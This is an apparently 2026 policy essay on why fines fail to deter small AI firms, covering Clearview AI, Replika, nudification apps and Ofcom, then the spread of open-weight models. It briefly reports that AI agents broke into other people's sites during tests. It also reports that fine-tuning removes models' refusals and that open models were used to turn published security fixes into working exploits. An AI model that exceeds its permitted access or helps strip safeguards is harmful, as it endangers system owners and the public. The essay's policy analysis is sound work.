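### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copies photos of faces from public websites and social media, turns each face into a string of numbers, and sells searches of the database. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets other pictures of that person, with links to the pages they came from.

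Clearview AI is small. *Clearview AI revenue*, a page from the data broker Latka, lists 30 employees in January 2025, a figure taken from LinkedIn. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI targets US federal govt facial recognition contracts with new co-CEOs* reports $16 million in annual recurring revenue and no profit. Latka gives revenue of $25 million without a source. Both revenue figures are well within the EU's SME limits.

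The New York Times exposed Clearview's business in January 2020, and privacy groups filed complaints across Europe the following year. The Dutch authority also opened an investigation on its own initiative, according to the EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. By late 2024, six national authorities had found against the company.

| Authority | Decision | Clearview's response |
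|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million, May 2022 | Appealed, and the case continues |
| Italy | €20 million, 2022 | Neither paid nor deleted the data |
| Greece | €20 million, July 2022 | Nobody accepted the notice |
| France | €20 million, October 2022, plus €5.2 million in April 2023 | Sent no proof of compliance |
| Austria | No fine; orders to erase one person's data and appoint an EU representative, May 2023 | No representative appointed |
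| Netherlands | €30.5 million, September 2024 | Rejected the authority's jurisdiction |

The French entries come from the EDPB's *Facial recognition*, and the Austrian orders come from its *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023). Vlačihová notes in *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech overview of the cases, that Clearview still has no EU representative.

The fines inside the EU total €95.7 million, six or seven times Clearview's yearly revenue. Three of them are the maximum GDPR allows for a single breach by a firm this size, and the Dutch fine can exceed that maximum only because it covers several breaches. The AI Act has banned the untargeted scraping of faces for recognition databases since February 2025, but it caps SMEs' fines for this at 7% of turnover, which would limit Clearview's fine to about $1.1 million, roughly a thirtieth of the Dutch one.

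The difference has had no practical effect so far. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon and Italy's IrpiMedia, found that the company had not paid any of its fines by April 2025.

The Greek case shows how collection fails. The data protection authority sent its decision to the foreign ministry, which passed it to the consulate in New York, where Clearview has its legal address. A consular note from September 2024, more than two years after the fine, records that no representative came to receive it. Greece's tax authority would normally collect such a debt, but the data protection authority told Solomon that it could not even register a debt against a company with no economic activity in Europe. No treaty obliges American courts to help. According to a 2021 study for the EDPB, many countries, including the United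 States, do not recognise foreign administrative penalties.

Italy got no further through its own consulate, and its state lawyers recommended hiring an American law firm. According to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*, Guido Scorza, a member of the Italian authority, was working with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2025 to notify the company officially. Scorza hoped an American judge could then order it to cooperate. France gave Clearview two months to prove compliance and, after receiving no response, added €5.2 million to the debt, which it could not collect.

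An official at the Greek authority told Solomon that it chose the maximum fine over a reprimand for its symbolic weight and did not expect payment. Such a fine is meant as a warning to other companies, but those without assets in Europe could conclude from the outcome that they can avoid paying too.

European regulators had more success with Clearview's customers, which they could locate and fine. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using the service, and the Dutch authority has warned Dutch organisations that they risk heavy penalties for using it. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU. The pressure on customers may have helped keep it out of the European market, but it didn't protect the people in the photographs. The database held more than 30 billion images when Austria ruled in 2023 and now holds more than 70 billion, according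 to the company's profile on Biometric Update's *Clearview AI* page.

Large companies also leave fines unpaid for years. The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and received barely €20 million. A court must confirm each Irish fine before it becomes payable, and the companies contest them. But Google and Meta have offices and bank accounts in Ireland, so they will probably have to pay any fine the courts uphold. Clearview has nothing to lose in the EU, so it never challenged the decisions there.

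### Managers in place of the company

When regulators cannot reach a company's assets, personal liability may still deter managers who want to visit Europe. Aleid Wolfsen, chair of the Dutch data protection authority, argued in 2024 that directors are already liable if they know of a GDPR breach, have the power to stop it and do not, as Biometric Update's *Dutch data regulator fines Clearview AI €30M, wants personal liability for CEO* reports. The authority confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was investigating Clearview's directors on that basis, and it has also asked lawmakers to consider criminal penalties.

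On 28 October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives. GDPR lets member states make some breaches a crime, and Austria has done so. A criminal case can target individuals and use EU-wide procedures for pursuing suspects, and noyb says that convicted executives could go to jail, especially if they travel to Europe. Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) describes the same possible penalties. Neither the Dutch inquiry nor the Austrian complaint has led to a publicly reported charge or fine against a manager.

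Personal liability is a modest threat to an American executive who can avoid travelling to Europe. It would be much stronger against the owner of a small firm in Lyon or Porto, who can't escape it by closing the company. If a company can't pay its fine, making its owner personally liable is therefore better than raising the maximum fine, provided that the owner lives where the liability can be enforced.

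### The British appeal

The UK is the only European country where Clearview has gone to court over a fine. The First-tier Tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal reversed most of that ruling in October 2025, holding that Clearview's work is related to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that serving foreign police forces does not take it outside British law (ICO, *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc*, 2025).

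Clearview then obtained permission to appeal, and the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, the three questions before the judges are whether Clearview itself monitors people in the UK, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether work for foreign governments is exempt. The court has not yet ruled.

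If the ICO won, the case would go back to the First-tier Tribunal, which has yet to consider whether the fine and the accompanying order were justified. Even if the tribunal upheld the fine, the ICO would have the same trouble collecting it in New York as everyone else. The order seems to worry Clearview at least as much as the fine. The company told the court that having to delete data could end its business, according to Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*. Clearview has an incentive to say this whether or not it is true, but it would have less reason to spend four years fighting the order if it expected to ignore it.

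### What Clearview's victims won in America

American plaintiffs could reach the company, but it lacked the money to pay large damages. Several class actions followed the 2020 exposé, including claims under the Illinois biometric privacy law. According to the appeals court's opinion in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (Hamilton, 2026), settlement talks collapsed in 2022 because Clearview could not make a large immediate payment. The mediator, a retired judge who had seen its accounts, attested that it could not pay a judgment in the tens of millions of dollars.

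The two sides agreed that the victims would receive the equivalent of a 23% stake in Clearview, payable if the company was sold or listed on the stock market. The stake was worth about $52 million based on Clearview's estimated value of $225 million in January 2024. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17% of the company's revenue from the date of approval, or about $2.7 million a year on annual revenue of $16 million. None of the eight original class representatives accepted the deal. Their lawyers had variously proposed suing Clearview into bankruptcy, pursuing its customers, or settling for a court order without damages.

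In July 2026 the appeals court threw out the approval of the settlement because nobody had represented the people outside Illinois, California, New York and Virginia, who were to receive one share for every ten given to an Illinois resident. The court did not object in principle to paying victims in shares, even though they would then gain when the company that scanned their faces grows. The parties must now negotiate again or go to trial.

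This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem in practice. Even if the victims had won at trial, they might have collected only a small fraction of their damages, so the size of the legal claim hardly affected the negotiation. The settlement depended mainly on how much the company could pay and still survive.

A separate lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union did change how Clearview operates. The 2022 settlement permanently barred Clearview from giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with the Illinois law, and required it to let Illinois residents opt out. The appeals court notes that Clearview's only customers since then have been government agencies and their contractors, and that when new privacy laws in other states required an opt-out, Clearview either offered one or stopped doing business there. The enforceable American court order changed Clearview's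 conduct more than €95.7 million in European fines did, although Clearview still scrapes photographs.

### Luka and the order that arrived before the fine

Luka, a San Francisco start-up, makes Replika, a chatbot that users can treat as a friend or romantic partner. Luka publishes neither its revenue nor its headcount, so it is unclear whether it counts as an SME under the EU definition. On 2 February 2023 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent order against the company. The Garante was worried that Replika had no age checks and gave replies unsuitable for children and vulnerable adults. It had learned of these problems from press reports and its own tests of the chatbot.

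The order stopped Luka from handling Italian users' data, and the company withdrew Replika from Italy. That June the authority suspended the order on conditions that included better age checks. The Garante did not fine Luka until 10 April 2025, when it imposed a €5 million penalty and ordered the company to comply, according to EDPB's *AI* summary of the case. Garante's *AI* (2025), published that May, also announced a second investigation into how Luka trains its model.

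Luka answered the regulator, changed its product and challenged the fine in court, none of which Clearview did in Italy. The most likely reason is money. Luka had subscribers in Italy and reached them through Apple's and Google's app stores, so losing access cost it revenue within days, without the authority having to seize anything. By the time the fine came, 26 months after the urgent order, the company had made most of its changes.

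It is uncertain whether the state will ever receive the €5 million. Italian law let Luka settle by paying half before the appeal deadline, but it went to court instead. A Rome court has since annulled the same authority's €15 million fine on OpenAI. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* says the March 2026 judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point about cross-border cases. That point may not apply to Luka. Still, a small company watching both cases would have reason to fear an urgent order more than a fine.

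### Apps that make fake nude pictures

Websites and apps that "undress" people in ordinary photographs are often tiny operations, and some of their owners hide their identities. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, studied 85 such sites in 2025 and found that together they drew an average of 18.5 million visitors a month. It estimated that they might earn up to $36 million a year in total.

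San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 of the most visited sites in August 2024. By June 2025, ten were offline or no longer accessible in California, and one operator, Briver LLC, had agreed to pay $100,000 and stay out of the business. Ten of 16 is the closest thing to a success rate for this trade, but it overstates the lawsuit's effect because a site that blocks Californians still serves everyone else, and the count misses operators who reopen under another name. Nobody has published a figure for how often operators do that.

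Some operators come back repeatedly. In June 2025, Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI apps, after it kept advertising on Facebook and Instagram despite Meta's removals. A new advertiser account costs almost nothing to open, so the removals only delayed the company.

ClothOff, one of the best-known services, has been even harder to act against. The company behind it is registered in the British Virgin Islands. In October 2025 the Garante ordered it to stop handling Italian users' data, the same measure that had worked on Luka. That month a New Jersey teenager whose classmates had used the service sued it, and her lawyers struggled to deliver the court papers, as the Greek consulate had with Clearview. The Guardian reported in 2024 that customers' payments to ClothOff were disguised as purchases from an unrelated business, which makes it hard for card companies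 to cut the service off.

App stores can act faster than courts, but they often wait for a complaint from outside. In January 2026, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog, identified 55 such apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's. Each company then removed or suspended around 30. Both already had rules against them, so the apps had either passed review or changed after being approved.

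The EU's ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, puts the maximum fine at €35 million, but small operators fall under the much lower SME ceiling, and a newly registered shell company might claim that its ceiling is zero. Stanciuc also reports that Commission officials have questioned Apple, Google and Meta about their platforms' role in distributing such apps. All three companies have staff in Europe and a great deal to lose, and an operator that loses its place in the app stores and its advertising loses most of its customers, wherever it is registered.

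### Ofcom and small risky websites

The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, has dealt with many such companies since the Online Safety Act's duties began to apply in 2025. The Act requires websites to protect users from illegal content and to keep children away from pornography. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, with no lower ceiling for small firms. Ofcom also set up a team for small but risky services.

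Ofcom's early fines were far below the maximum. In October 2025 it fined 4chan, an American message board with a handful of staff, £20,000 for ignoring a request for information, plus £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. 4chan and the forum Kiwi Farms had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that British law can't bind American websites. The next month Ofcom fined Itai Tech, which ran a nudification site, £50,000 for having no age checks and £5,000 for not answering questions. In December it fined AVS Group, a Belize company with 18 pornography sites, £1 million for inadequate age checks and £50,000 for failing to respond.

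Ofcom's announcements list the fines it imposes but don't show how much it has collected. Raising 4chan's fine to £18 million would not have made it easier to collect in the United States. Ofcom can put more pressure on companies like 4chan by asking a court to make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop serving a site.

Many small services chose to leave countries where regulators acted against them. When Ofcom investigated file-sharing sites that people used to spread child abuse images, 1Fichier and Gofile installed software that recognises known abuse images, and several others blocked visitors from the UK. In 2025, a British company behind some of the most popular nudification sites withdrew from Australia after a warning from the country's online safety regulator.

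Blocking users in a country is a cheap and usually lawful way to comply, and it protects people there who don't try to get around the block. But it also moves the harm to places with weaker regulators, and the block can be incomplete. An online suicide forum that Ofcom was investigating blocked UK visitors in July 2025, but by November Ofcom had evidence that people in the UK could still reach it through a copy of the site at another address.

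High maximum fines also frightened people whom Ofcom had little interest in punishing. In December 2024 Dee Kitchen, who ran about 300 small community forums, including one for London cyclists, announced that they would all close. Kitchen cited the £18 million maximum and the personal risk of running the sites alone. Volunteers later kept the cycling forum going. The same maximum was a serious threat to Kitchen but hardly any threat to 4chan, because Kitchen lived within reach of a British court and had a home and savings to lose, while 4chan had no base or assets in the UK.

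## How dangerous AI capability reaches small users

A nudification app does one harmful thing, but small operators can now download models that write software, find security flaws and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Fines barely deter small firms, and how much that matters depends partly on how soon such abilities become available outside the leading laboratories, what they cost by then, and who uses them.

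### How far behind the downloadable models are

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and alter it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index that combines several benchmarks. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

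The lag grows by a day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when its weights came out in November. These figures leave out models that laboratories have built but not released, so the lag behind the strongest existing model is probably longer.

Three months is near the low end of the estimates. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may explain part of the difference.

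Open models are further behind at finding and exploiting security flaws, the ability that worries governments most now. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the best closed models stood six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the previous version, GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at cyber tasks when it came out, but still well below the best closed American models.

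AISI also tested whole attacks on a simulated company network, which a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over, in 32 steps. On average, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model four months older, up to step 11 and then stalled. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one would probably have been harder to take over. An open model of mid-2026 could therefore do much of an intruder's work, but not all of it.

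### What it costs

The lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold each year, according to *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a summary of research at Epoch AI. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

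The price of an AI ability falls fastest when the ability is new, by about 75-fold a year, compared with 4.7-fold a year two years later. A dangerous ability would therefore become affordable most quickly just after it appeared, when defenders have had the least time to prepare.

These prices cover only answering test questions. An attack also involves failed attempts, checking, and someone to act on the results. But open models are cheap for long tasks too. At list prices, a full-length run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, which got less far.

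Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for about $1,000 each. If that cost fell 13-fold a year, it would be $77 after one year and $6 after two, while the AI Act's maximum fine for a firm with a given turnover would stay the same.

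### Why small users gain access while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how AI can spread to small users without large developers losing their lead. Each year, better chips and algorithms lower the cost of training a model to a given level of performance (the "access effect"). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The same improvements also increase the performance that a given budget buys (the "performance effect").

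Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model that costs $1 billion to train, and that the cost falls tenfold each year. After three years a company with $1 million can train a model with the same ability, and after six years a hobbyist with $1,000 can. By then, a developer that still spends $1 billion on each model will have far better ones. By this argument, the largest developers usually encounter a dangerous ability first and have some years to warn governments and build defences before small actors can recreate it.

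Publishing a model's weights removes most of that delay, because anyone can then use the model without paying to train it. Pilz and colleagues discuss this as one of several ways reality departs from their simple model. Published weights have become the main way for small users to get powerful models that they control. The delay for cyber abilities is now about half a year, which is much too short for a small actor to have caught up by training its own model.

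Half a year helps only if defenders use it well. A company with access to the strongest closed model can look for flaws in its own software before attackers have a model good enough to find them. This works less well in biology. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design.

### Evidence of harm

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which someone altered another developer's model and caused harm with it. They suggest that the link between an alteration and a harm is hard to prove, and that news reports tend to cover what a system did rather than which model it ran on. Fake sexual images are the most likely examples, because altered versions of image generators such as Stable Diffusion have made deepfakes more realistic.

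The Firefox and AISI experiments show that a small budget buys real hacking ability. Criminals may combine automated tools with cheap open models, or buy access to a closed model from a reseller. Individuals and small groups would probably gain the most, since a large gang could already pay skilled people. If resold access is easy to find, restricting open weights alone would not keep strong models from these smaller users.

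*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled trial that predates the current models. In summer 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, attempting tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

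So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, an experiment of this size would have detected it only about a third of the time. People with AI got further through the intermediate steps. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

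AI helped novices much more with computer-based biology tasks than with laboratory work. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% and sometimes brought them close to expert level. Participants in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching.

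Given the usual lag, models as good as those in the trial have been available to download for some time. The trial is therefore a fair guide to how much open models of early 2026 could help a beginner with a laboratory, but a poor one for the models of December 2026. So far, the best-documented harm from small users of AI is fake sexual images. Test results are more worrying for hacking than for biology.

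### Three kinds of small user

| Small user | Capability within reach | Main law | Can a fine reach them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business with a bought-in tool | A strong model, with the vendor's safeguards and monitoring | Deployer duties in the AI Act; GDPR | Yes, if a regulator finds the breach |
| Small firm building a risky service on an open model | Months behind the best, with safeguards it can remove | Provider duties and bans in the AI Act; GDPR | Only if it has assets where the regulator can collect |
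| Concealed or criminal user | The same open models, and perhaps resold access to closed ones | Criminal law | Hardly ever |

A recruitment agency that ranks CVs with a commercial chatbot could, in principle, use the same model to find flaws in its competitors' websites. It has no wish to do so, and the vendor might notice and close its account if it tried. Any harm it causes is likely to come from careless use, such as rejecting good applicants. This kind of business is the easiest to fine because it has a registered address, a bank account and a reason to stay in the country.

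Firms that build services on open models vary more, and include clinics' software suppliers, security companies and operators of nudification sites. Williams and colleagues call anyone who modifies another developer's model a "downstream developer" and estimate that there are at least thousands of them. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted over 900,000, many of them apparently modified versions of others.

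Modifying a model costs little. Additional training on a small set of examples, known as fine-tuning, typically costs less than 1% of the original training, and it can greatly improve a model in one field or remove its refusals. It can also weaken safeguards by accident, as it did in one experiment that Williams and colleagues describe, where the training data was ordinary and harmless. A dentist's software supplier could therefore make a model unsafe without knowing it, and no vendor would be monitoring the model to warn them.

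Criminals can use the same models as these firms. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses. A criminal can download the model without creating an account or giving a name, and a regulator can't fine a user it can't identify, however high the maximum fine is.

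The three kinds of user overlap, since a legitimate firm can sell a service that criminals misuse, and a criminal can set up a company. Still, relying on fines is a problem because they generally work best on the businesses least likely to cause a catastrophe and worst on the people who intend to cause one.

### Which law covers which harm

The AI Act's deployer duties depend on how a system is used, regardless of how capable it is. A simple program that sorts CVs or scores borrowers falls under Article 26, while a far more capable model that searches for security flaws usually doesn't, because that use is not on the Act's high-risk list.

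An attacker who breaks into a hospital's computers with an open model has therefore probably broken no deployer duty, but the attack itself is a crime. A 2013 EU directive on attacks against information systems requires member states to set maximum prison sentences of at least two years for most such offences, and at least five years when the attack causes serious damage or targets critical infrastructure. Some AI Act rules might also apply to criminals. For example, a fraudster who clones the voice of a victim's relative has failed to label a deepfake, but a prosecutor who can prove the fraud has little need to rely on the labelling violation.

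Prison can deter people who own nothing and so have no reason to fear a fine, but only if they can be caught, and many attackers work from countries that will not extradite them. Raising the AI Act's maximum fine for small firms from €60,000 to €15 million would make no difference to such people.

Some accidents fall under neither body of law. For example, a web design studio might run an open model as an autonomous agent to test its clients' sites, and the agent might break into somebody else's site, as laboratories' models did during tests in summer 2026. Security testing is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the criminal offences in the EU directive require intent. The victim could sue for damages, but a studio with €40,000 in assets couldn't pay for €2 million of harm.

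Small businesses are also targets. AISI notes that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has encouraged organisations to invest in basic security. For an ordinary firm, installing updates and using strong passwords may be the most useful response to dangerous AI. The AI Act does not require this of a shop, but GDPR requires any firm that holds personal data to protect it. A breach of that duty is easier to detect than an unsupervised hiring tool, because a successful attack exposes it and the firm must normally report the loss of data. More attackers with cheap models would therefore make careless firms more likely to be caught, even if the regulator hired no more staff.

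### The case for regulating developers instead

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, and they have money, lawyers and a reputation to lose. The AI Office wrote to just over 30 companies in its first months of enforcement, while national regulators are responsible for millions of potential deployers. Small providers of general-purpose models get no lower maximum fine, and American state laws aimed at large developers rest on the same reasoning. Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest investors in computing power can address the most severe risks, at least for a time, because dangerous abilities usually appear first in those investors' models.

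Rules for developers leave a gap when someone else changes the model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treated a company that modifies a general-purpose model as a provider of that model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning normally takes less than a hundredth of that computing power, so a small firm that removes a model's safeguards stays far below the threshold. If it then offers the altered model for a use that is not on the high-risk list, it may have no AI Act duties beyond labelling and telling people they are talking to a machine. The size of the fine is then irrelevant because the firm has broken no rule.

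Williams and colleagues set out three ways to deal with this:

- Put duties directly on firms that modify models, for instance to test for new dangerous abilities and report incidents.
- Make the original developers limit what others can do to their models.
- Issue voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

They expect that duties on the original developers will be necessary, and want governments to add guidance now and hold direct duties on modifiers in reserve. But developers cannot foresee every change that others will make, and may respond to liability by forbidding harmless ones. Guidance won't stop people who want the dangerous version. Under direct duties, thousands of small firms would struggle to follow rules written for large laboratories.

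Direct duties would be easier to enforce if they covered only firms that modify the most capable models. If Germany had 500 such firms, an invented figure, and its regulator carried out 330 full inspections a year, about two in three firms could expect an inspection each year. If testing a modified model cost €50,000 a year, a firm would still save money by skipping the tests, because its expected fine under the AI Act's €60,000 ceiling would be about €40,000. If it could lose €300,000, the expected loss would be about €200,000 and it would test the model. The cap hardly affects ordinary deployers' decisions because regulators so rarely find them, but it could make the rule fail for a small, closely inspected group with expensive duties.

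### How a weak rule can backfire

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) argue in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* that rules binding only the smaller partner can reduce safety. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose AI system and decides how much to invest in its safety. A specialist firm then adapts the system for a particular trade and can make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with the quality of the finished product.

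A simplified version with invented numbers shows the effect. Each unit of safety brings in €2 million from customers, which the partners split equally. Whoever adds x units pays x² million euros, so half a unit costs €250,000.

| Minimum safety set by the regulator | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | €750,000 | €750,000 |
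| 0.8 for the specialist's product only | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | €800,000 | €160,000 |
| 0.6 for the developer and 1.2 for the finished product | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | €840,000 | €840,000 |

Without rules, the developer and the specialist each invest half a unit in safety. If a rule requires the specialist's product to reach 0.8, the developer can stop investing because the specialist has to make up the difference. The developer then earns slightly more than without the rule, the specialist's profit falls sharply, and customers get a less safe product.

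Minimum standards for both partners prevent this, and in the example they make both richer. Each partner pays the whole cost of any safety it adds but receives only half the revenue, so without a rule both invest too little. The rule commits each to do more if the other does too. Small firms therefore have a reason to support rules for their suppliers.

Laufer and colleagues assume penalties strict enough that everybody complies, but capped fines for small firms may not be that strict. In the second row, a specialist that ignored the rule would add half a unit of safety and earn €250,000 instead of €160,000. The extra €90,000 is more than the €60,000 maximum fine for a firm with €2 million in turnover, so the firm would gain even if the regulator caught it every year. If the developer had relied on the specialist to comply and invested nothing, the final product would have a safety level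 of 0.5, half the level without regulation. A developer that expected this would keep investing, because its own revenue would otherwise fall.

The model applies to markets where customers value safety, such as banks buying credit-scoring tools, but not to the markets for fake nude pictures or hacking tools, where buyers would pay nothing for a safer version.

### Weights that nobody can recall

The strongest objection to relying on developers is that they cannot control models whose weights they have already released. AISI points out that a company that releases the weights permanently loses the power to monitor users, improve its filters or withdraw the model, since anyone can copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model privately. The AI Act lets authorities order the recall of a dangerous system, and a hosting site would have to take it down, but this would not delete the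 copies on private computers.

A fine can punish the developer after a model's release and may make the next developer more careful, but it can't undo the release. Rules on developers therefore have to work before release, for example by requiring tests for dangerous abilities and forbidding the release of models that fail. Pilz and colleagues recommend that developers give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers.

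The leading open-weight models come from China, which limits what European or American rules can achieve. If a law stopped American companies from publishing models like Amazon Ergo, users could switch to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months more advanced. The EU can ban a Chinese model from its market and fine the company behind it, but a developer with no assets in Europe could ignore the fine, as Clearview AI did. Only an agreement that included China would substantially slow the supply of new open models.

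Restrictions on open models would also hurt ordinary small businesses. A law practice can run an open model on its own computers and never send a client's file to another company. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by the organisation behind Firefox, describes East African farmers who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on the phone without a signal. It also reports that US policymakers debated a ban on open weights in summer 2026 and decided against one. Mozilla favours open software, but AISI, which has no such stake, lists similar benefits.

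Companies that host models or rent out computing power are a second point of control. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large cloud providers could check who their customers are, watch for suspicious activity and shut down models that are causing harm. They note that Amazon's cloud service dropped the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, so providers can act quickly when they choose to.

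Hosts have some control over the use of the strongest open models because the models are so large. Amazon Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would take up over 500 gigabytes of memory even when compressed, far more than an office computer has. Most small users who want such a model must therefore rent machines or buy access from a host.

That advantage is temporary. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If the finding still holds, and a closed model's abilities take three to seven months to appear in an open one, hosts have five to nine months before users can run an equally capable model at home. Checks on customers could delay criminals during that time, but a host in a country that doesn't require them could undercut those that comply.

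After that, protection has to come from outside the model. For biology, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which work the same way whichever model a customer has used. Software has no comparable supplier who could screen orders, so defenders have to find and fix flaws quickly. The Firefox experiment shows how little time they have, because attackers can start from the published fix while users are still waiting for the update.
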